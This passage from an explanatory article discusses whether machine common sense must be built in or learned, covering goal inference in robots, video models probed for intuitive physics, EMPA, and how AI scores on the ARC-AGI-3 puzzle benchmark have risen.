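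Help with one kind of question did not always improve answers to another. When the prompt included an answered example from a closely related story, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on behaviour questions rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its accuracy on reasonableness questions fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. GPT-5 is the newest model in either study, so the gap may be smaller in the leading models of late 2026. Both studies mainly concern what people know. An assistant could have similar trouble using a goal it has correctly identified, but these tests do not measure that.

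### When the inferred goal is wrong

A planner can pursue a wrong goal as competently as the right one. If the robot in the opening example infers that red things belong on the tray, it will find the red bowl in any kitchen and carry it around obstacles to the tray. This mistake is harder to notice than when a robot that copies movements grasps at empty air, because the planning robot looks as if it is doing its job.

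A robot that has inferred the wrong goal may still succeed in a few new scenes. In a house where only the mugs are red, a robot that targets red objects instead of mugs will do the right thing at first, but it will fail once there is a blue mug. In the RIR experiment, the baselines sometimes succeeded in new scenes without ever having inferred the right goal.

A robot can reduce the risk by tracking several possible goals and asking the person when those goals call for different actions. RIR scores several programs but acts only on the highest-scoring one. Zandonati and colleagues suggest using RIR's uncertainty to make learning interactive. If the two possible goals have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the robot's uncertainty about the mug is 0.97 bits, and repeating the original demonstration would not reduce it. A demonstration with a red mug and a red bowl would remove it, because the person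 would move only the mug if the goal concerned mugs, but both objects if it concerned red things.

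## Must this understanding be built in, or can it be learned from data?

RIR has a built-in planner, built-in skills and a built-in way of dividing scenes into objects, while V-JEPA is a network that learns from video without any of these built in. Researchers disagree about which approach is more likely to give machines common sense, and about how much common sense people are born with.

### Four positions and what they predict

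Elizabeth Spelke, who tested infants with the ball and the shelf, argues that people are born with core knowledge of objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social partners, and that this knowledge evolved long before humans did. If she is right, infants should have this knowledge before they have seen enough to learn it.

Joshua Tenenbaum, Brenden Lake and Gary Marcus think that machines need similar structure, and that building some of it in is the practical way to make progress. Tenenbaum emphasises simulation, while Marcus wants explicit reasoning about things and their properties. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Marcus and Ernest Davis reject the hope that common sense will emerge from large amounts of text and video. They observe that developers can fix any single mistake, but that new ones keep turning up. If this view is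 right, systems with the right structure will learn from far fewer examples, and systems without it will keep making elementary mistakes however much data they receive.

Yann LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA at Meta, expects machines to learn how the world works mainly by predicting it. In this approach, designers supply a way of learning but no knowledge of objects or laws of motion. If he is right, networks trained only on video should develop physical expectations, and networks that predict abstract encodings should learn more than networks that predict pixels.

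Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. On this view, built-in structure helps at first but later loses its advantage.

Spelke's claim is about people, so it could be true even if machines don't need built-in knowledge. A machine might learn from data what infants inherit through evolution.

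### Learning physics from 28 hours of video

DeepMind's PLATO model, which was given the outline of each object, falls between these positions. Luis Piloto and colleagues, who describe it in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, based its design on a theory of how infants process objects. PLATO compresses each object in a frame into a separate code. A buffer records which code belongs to which object across frames, and the model uses this record to predict what will happen.

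After training on 28 hours of computer-generated video, the PLATO model made larger prediction errors on physically impossible events than on possible ones. Comparison networks that encoded the whole picture without dividing it into objects did not show the same pattern. The division into objects was built into PLATO, but the model learned from data how objects behave.

This result weakens one argument for inborn knowledge. An infant is awake for 28 hours in about three days, and for roughly 1,000 hours by the age of four months. An expectation that appears at four months could therefore be learned, at least by an infant who can already pick out objects. However, PLATO's videos were much simpler than an infant's surroundings and full of relevant events.

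PLATO's result is weaker evidence that machines need separate codes for objects. PLATO was given the objects' outlines, so it did not have to find them itself, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem in real video. V-JEPA later detected most impossible events in simple scenes without outlines or object codes.

### Training on what children see

If infants learn physics by watching, video of what they see might teach a network more than video from the web. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training a V-JEPA model with 215 million parameters on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. The study then compared the model's surprise at possible and impossible events in IntPhys 2 with that of other models.

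| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional video | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours of mixed video | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Guessing would score 50%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They suggest that children may learn physics partly by relating what they see to how they move, which a head camera doesn't record.

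The scores are compatible with that explanation but are weak evidence for it. With 506 pairs of videos, chance alone typically shifts a score by about two percentage points, so none of the four models is clearly better than the others. A network trained on 1.73 million hours of video scored only 52%, so the test can't show whether children's video is better or worse for training than other video.

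There are also simpler explanations for the failure. The 472 hours are less than half of what an infant has seen by four months. Because there was so little video, Su and colleagues also trained their model for 12,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for the original V-JEPA. IntPhys 2 may also be too hard for such models, since the network trained on 128 hours of instructional video had done much better on the original IntPhys. But difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because the network that Xu and Cai trained on infants' head-camera video stayed near 50% on simpler scenes too.

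A network may also contain information that its surprise scores don't reflect. Su and colleagues found that the scores for the possible and impossible videos in a pair were often so similar that a little noise could determine which was higher.

### Where video models hold physical information

In June 2026 Punzo and colleagues looked for this hidden information by training probes on the internal encodings of six video models. For IntPhys 2, they trained the probes on 151 scenes labelled with the right answers and tested them on 51 others. Each scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A probe got credit for a scene only if it rated both possible clips more plausible than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six.

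They also used MVP, the benchmark of nearly identical videos with opposite answers, and reduced its questions to whether an event was plausible. The table shows results for the most powerful type of probe, which can relate different moments in a video to each other.

| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys 2 scenes | MVP pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Encodings of hidden parts | 64.7% | 95.0% |
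| V-JEPA 2 | Encodings of hidden parts | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Encodings of hidden parts | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | Hidden pixels | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Hidden pixels | 58.8% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | Noise added to video | 48.4% | 83.0% |
| Guessing | | 17% | 25% |

All six models contained information that separates possible from impossible events, although none had a concept of objects built in. This information was weakest in the early layers. A simpler probe of V-JEPA 2 got 16% of IntPhys 2 scenes right, no better than guessing, when it used the encoding from a quarter of the way through the network, and 54% when it used the encoding from three quarters of the way through.

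If LeCun is right, V-JEPA should do better than VideoMAE. Among networks of the same size, V-JEPA was reliably better on MVP, but most other differences between the two families could have been due to chance. LTX-Video, the video generator, generally did worst. The models had trained on different videos, so even the reliable differences may not come from what each model learned to predict.

Punzo and colleagues checked that the probes were not just memorising the benchmarks. When they trained the probes on random labels, scores fell to 8–20% on IntPhys 2 and 9–17% on MVP. Shuffling the frames of the test videos lowered scores on MVP by 14 to 49 points, but made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1 on IntPhys 2. That model's probe apparently used cues that don't depend on the order of events, which is hard to reconcile with an understanding of motion.

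The study is therefore evidence that networks can acquire physical information from video alone. But to extract that information, the probes needed hundreds of clips labelled as possible or impossible, and infants don't receive such labels.

### Learning new games with built-in ideas

Built-in knowledge should help most when a learner has little time. Pedro Tsividis, Tenenbaum and colleagues tested this with a game-playing program called EMPA, which they describe in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA starts with the ideas that a game consists of objects, that objects affect one another when they touch, and that some of them are agents with goals. It has to discover the rules of each game, which it does in three steps:

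1. It explores by seeking out interactions whose effects it does not yet know.
2. It looks for a program, written as rules for a simple game engine, that would produce the events it has seen.
3. It plans by running that program to see where different actions would lead.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, some of which required quick reactions and others long-range planning. EMPA learned within minutes, about as fast as people did, while the deep learning agents of the time needed far more practice.

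The games suited EMPA unusually well. Most resemble games from a competition whose organisers define each game by its types of object and what happens when they collide, and EMPA's hypotheses take the same form. EMPA also did not have to find the objects in the picture. This is a large advantage, since people slowed down a lot when Dubey and colleagues hid the objects in their game. The deep learning agents began with no experience, so the comparison does not test what a system could do with knowledge it had learned elsewhere. EMPA is good evidence that the right structure makes fast learning possible, but not that designers have to supply it.

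### Discovering the rules and the goal

General models now face a similar test in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made puzzle games without instructions, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program receives only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out which cells form an object, what each action does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize designed the games to require the kind of core knowledge Spelke describes, but not language, trivia or vast amounts of training data.

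The score measures how efficiently a player learns. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, each completed level earns

(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. Here *a* is the number of actions the program took, and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game. Reasoning between actions is free. Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

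Suppose a program playing a three-level game takes as many actions as people on the first level, takes twice as many on the second and never finishes the third. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 25%. Because the ratio of people's actions to the program's is squared, a program that finishes every level with 20% more actions than people scores only 69%.

A score of 100% does not represent an average person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, in which at least two people solved each game. But in the 25 games with published results, people completed the whole game in only 42% of attempts (145 of 342). People who fail a level have no effect on its baseline. momom2, a forum user who read the benchmark's technical paper, objects that the method guarantees a high human score and then compares it with scores for AI systems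 that are penalised heavily for every extra action.

### How far AI systems have come

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. The table shows how quickly this changed. In the standard setup, the only thing a model keeps between moves is the notes it writes. The other setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning preserved |
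|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but the figures it lists for the other new models match their results with preserved reasoning.

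The effect of memory first became clear in July. The Decoder reports that the official setup had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Preserving and condensing that reasoning tripled the model's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that its standard setup treats all companies' models alike. That is a good reason to use it for comparing models, but preserving reasoning seems fairer when comparing models with people, who also remember what they were just thinking.

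Other systems add much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, makes a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without Schema and 95.4% with it, although the higher figure includes second attempts at games where the first attempt went badly. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

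Open models can also do well with such help. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.6% on a public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics processor. It runs short experiments and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Its underlying model was not trained on the test games.

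### What rising scores mean for the built-in view

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. As far as anyone has disclosed, its designers did not build in concepts of objects, agents or goals. The prediction that machines without such structure would stay far behind people in new environments has therefore failed, at least for games like these, and Sutton's prediction has held up better.

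But the models succeed partly by creating their own structure. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra. These methods resemble EMPA's, except that the models learned to use them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for symbolic world models for years, calls the result "extraordinarily vindicating" but cautions that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. He has a point about what a capable system needs to represent, but the results count against the further claim that people must build it in.

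Schema falls between the two positions because its designers built in a procedure, telling the model to identify objects and test rules, but supplied no facts about how objects behave. By November, general models scored about as well without this procedure.

The scores are much weaker evidence for LeCun's view. GPT-6 Astra and its rivals learned from text, code and pictures made by people who already had common sense. A model can learn from such material that doors need keys or that a player usually wants to reach a target, without discovering either by observation. Their developers may also have trained them on similar games. ARC Prize withholds the games it uses for official scores, but anyone can play the public ones, and players had submitted nearly a million results by the time of the human study.

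Success in these games also does not carry over reliably to the physical world. The games change only when the player acts, and every cell has an exact colour and position. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 but did far worse than people at matching the sound of drum strikes to video. The Bayesian model that solved the Baby Intuitions Benchmark also received exact positions. Both results suggest that machines now find it easier to reason about a well-described scene than to produce the description themselves.

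### The difference in data

V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 1,700 times as many hours of video as a four-month-old has been awake. This gap seems to favour inborn knowledge, but more efficient learning or a different kind of experience could also explain it. Infants see in depth, choose where to look and notice what happens when they move or touch something. Su and colleagues suggest training on BabyView, which combines children's head-camera video with measurements of the camera's movement. If that helped, it would show that the kind of experience explains some of the gap, but it would not rule out inborn knowledge.

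The comparison also exaggerates what infants have shown they can do. The 96% score on IntPhys 2 came from adults, and nobody has tested infants on it. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis, infants looked longer at unexpected events by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If looking times follow a normal distribution, a single infant would look longer at the unexpected event only about 60% of the time. Infants may know more than this suggests, since they also look away when they are tired or bored, but a video model's average surprise is a noisy measure too.

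Even an exact count of an infant's hours of experience would leave out evolution. Many millions of years of selection among animals that had to deal with objects and other agents shaped the infant's brain. Infants may therefore be born with knowledge of objects, or only with a tendency to attend to the right things and learn quickly from them.
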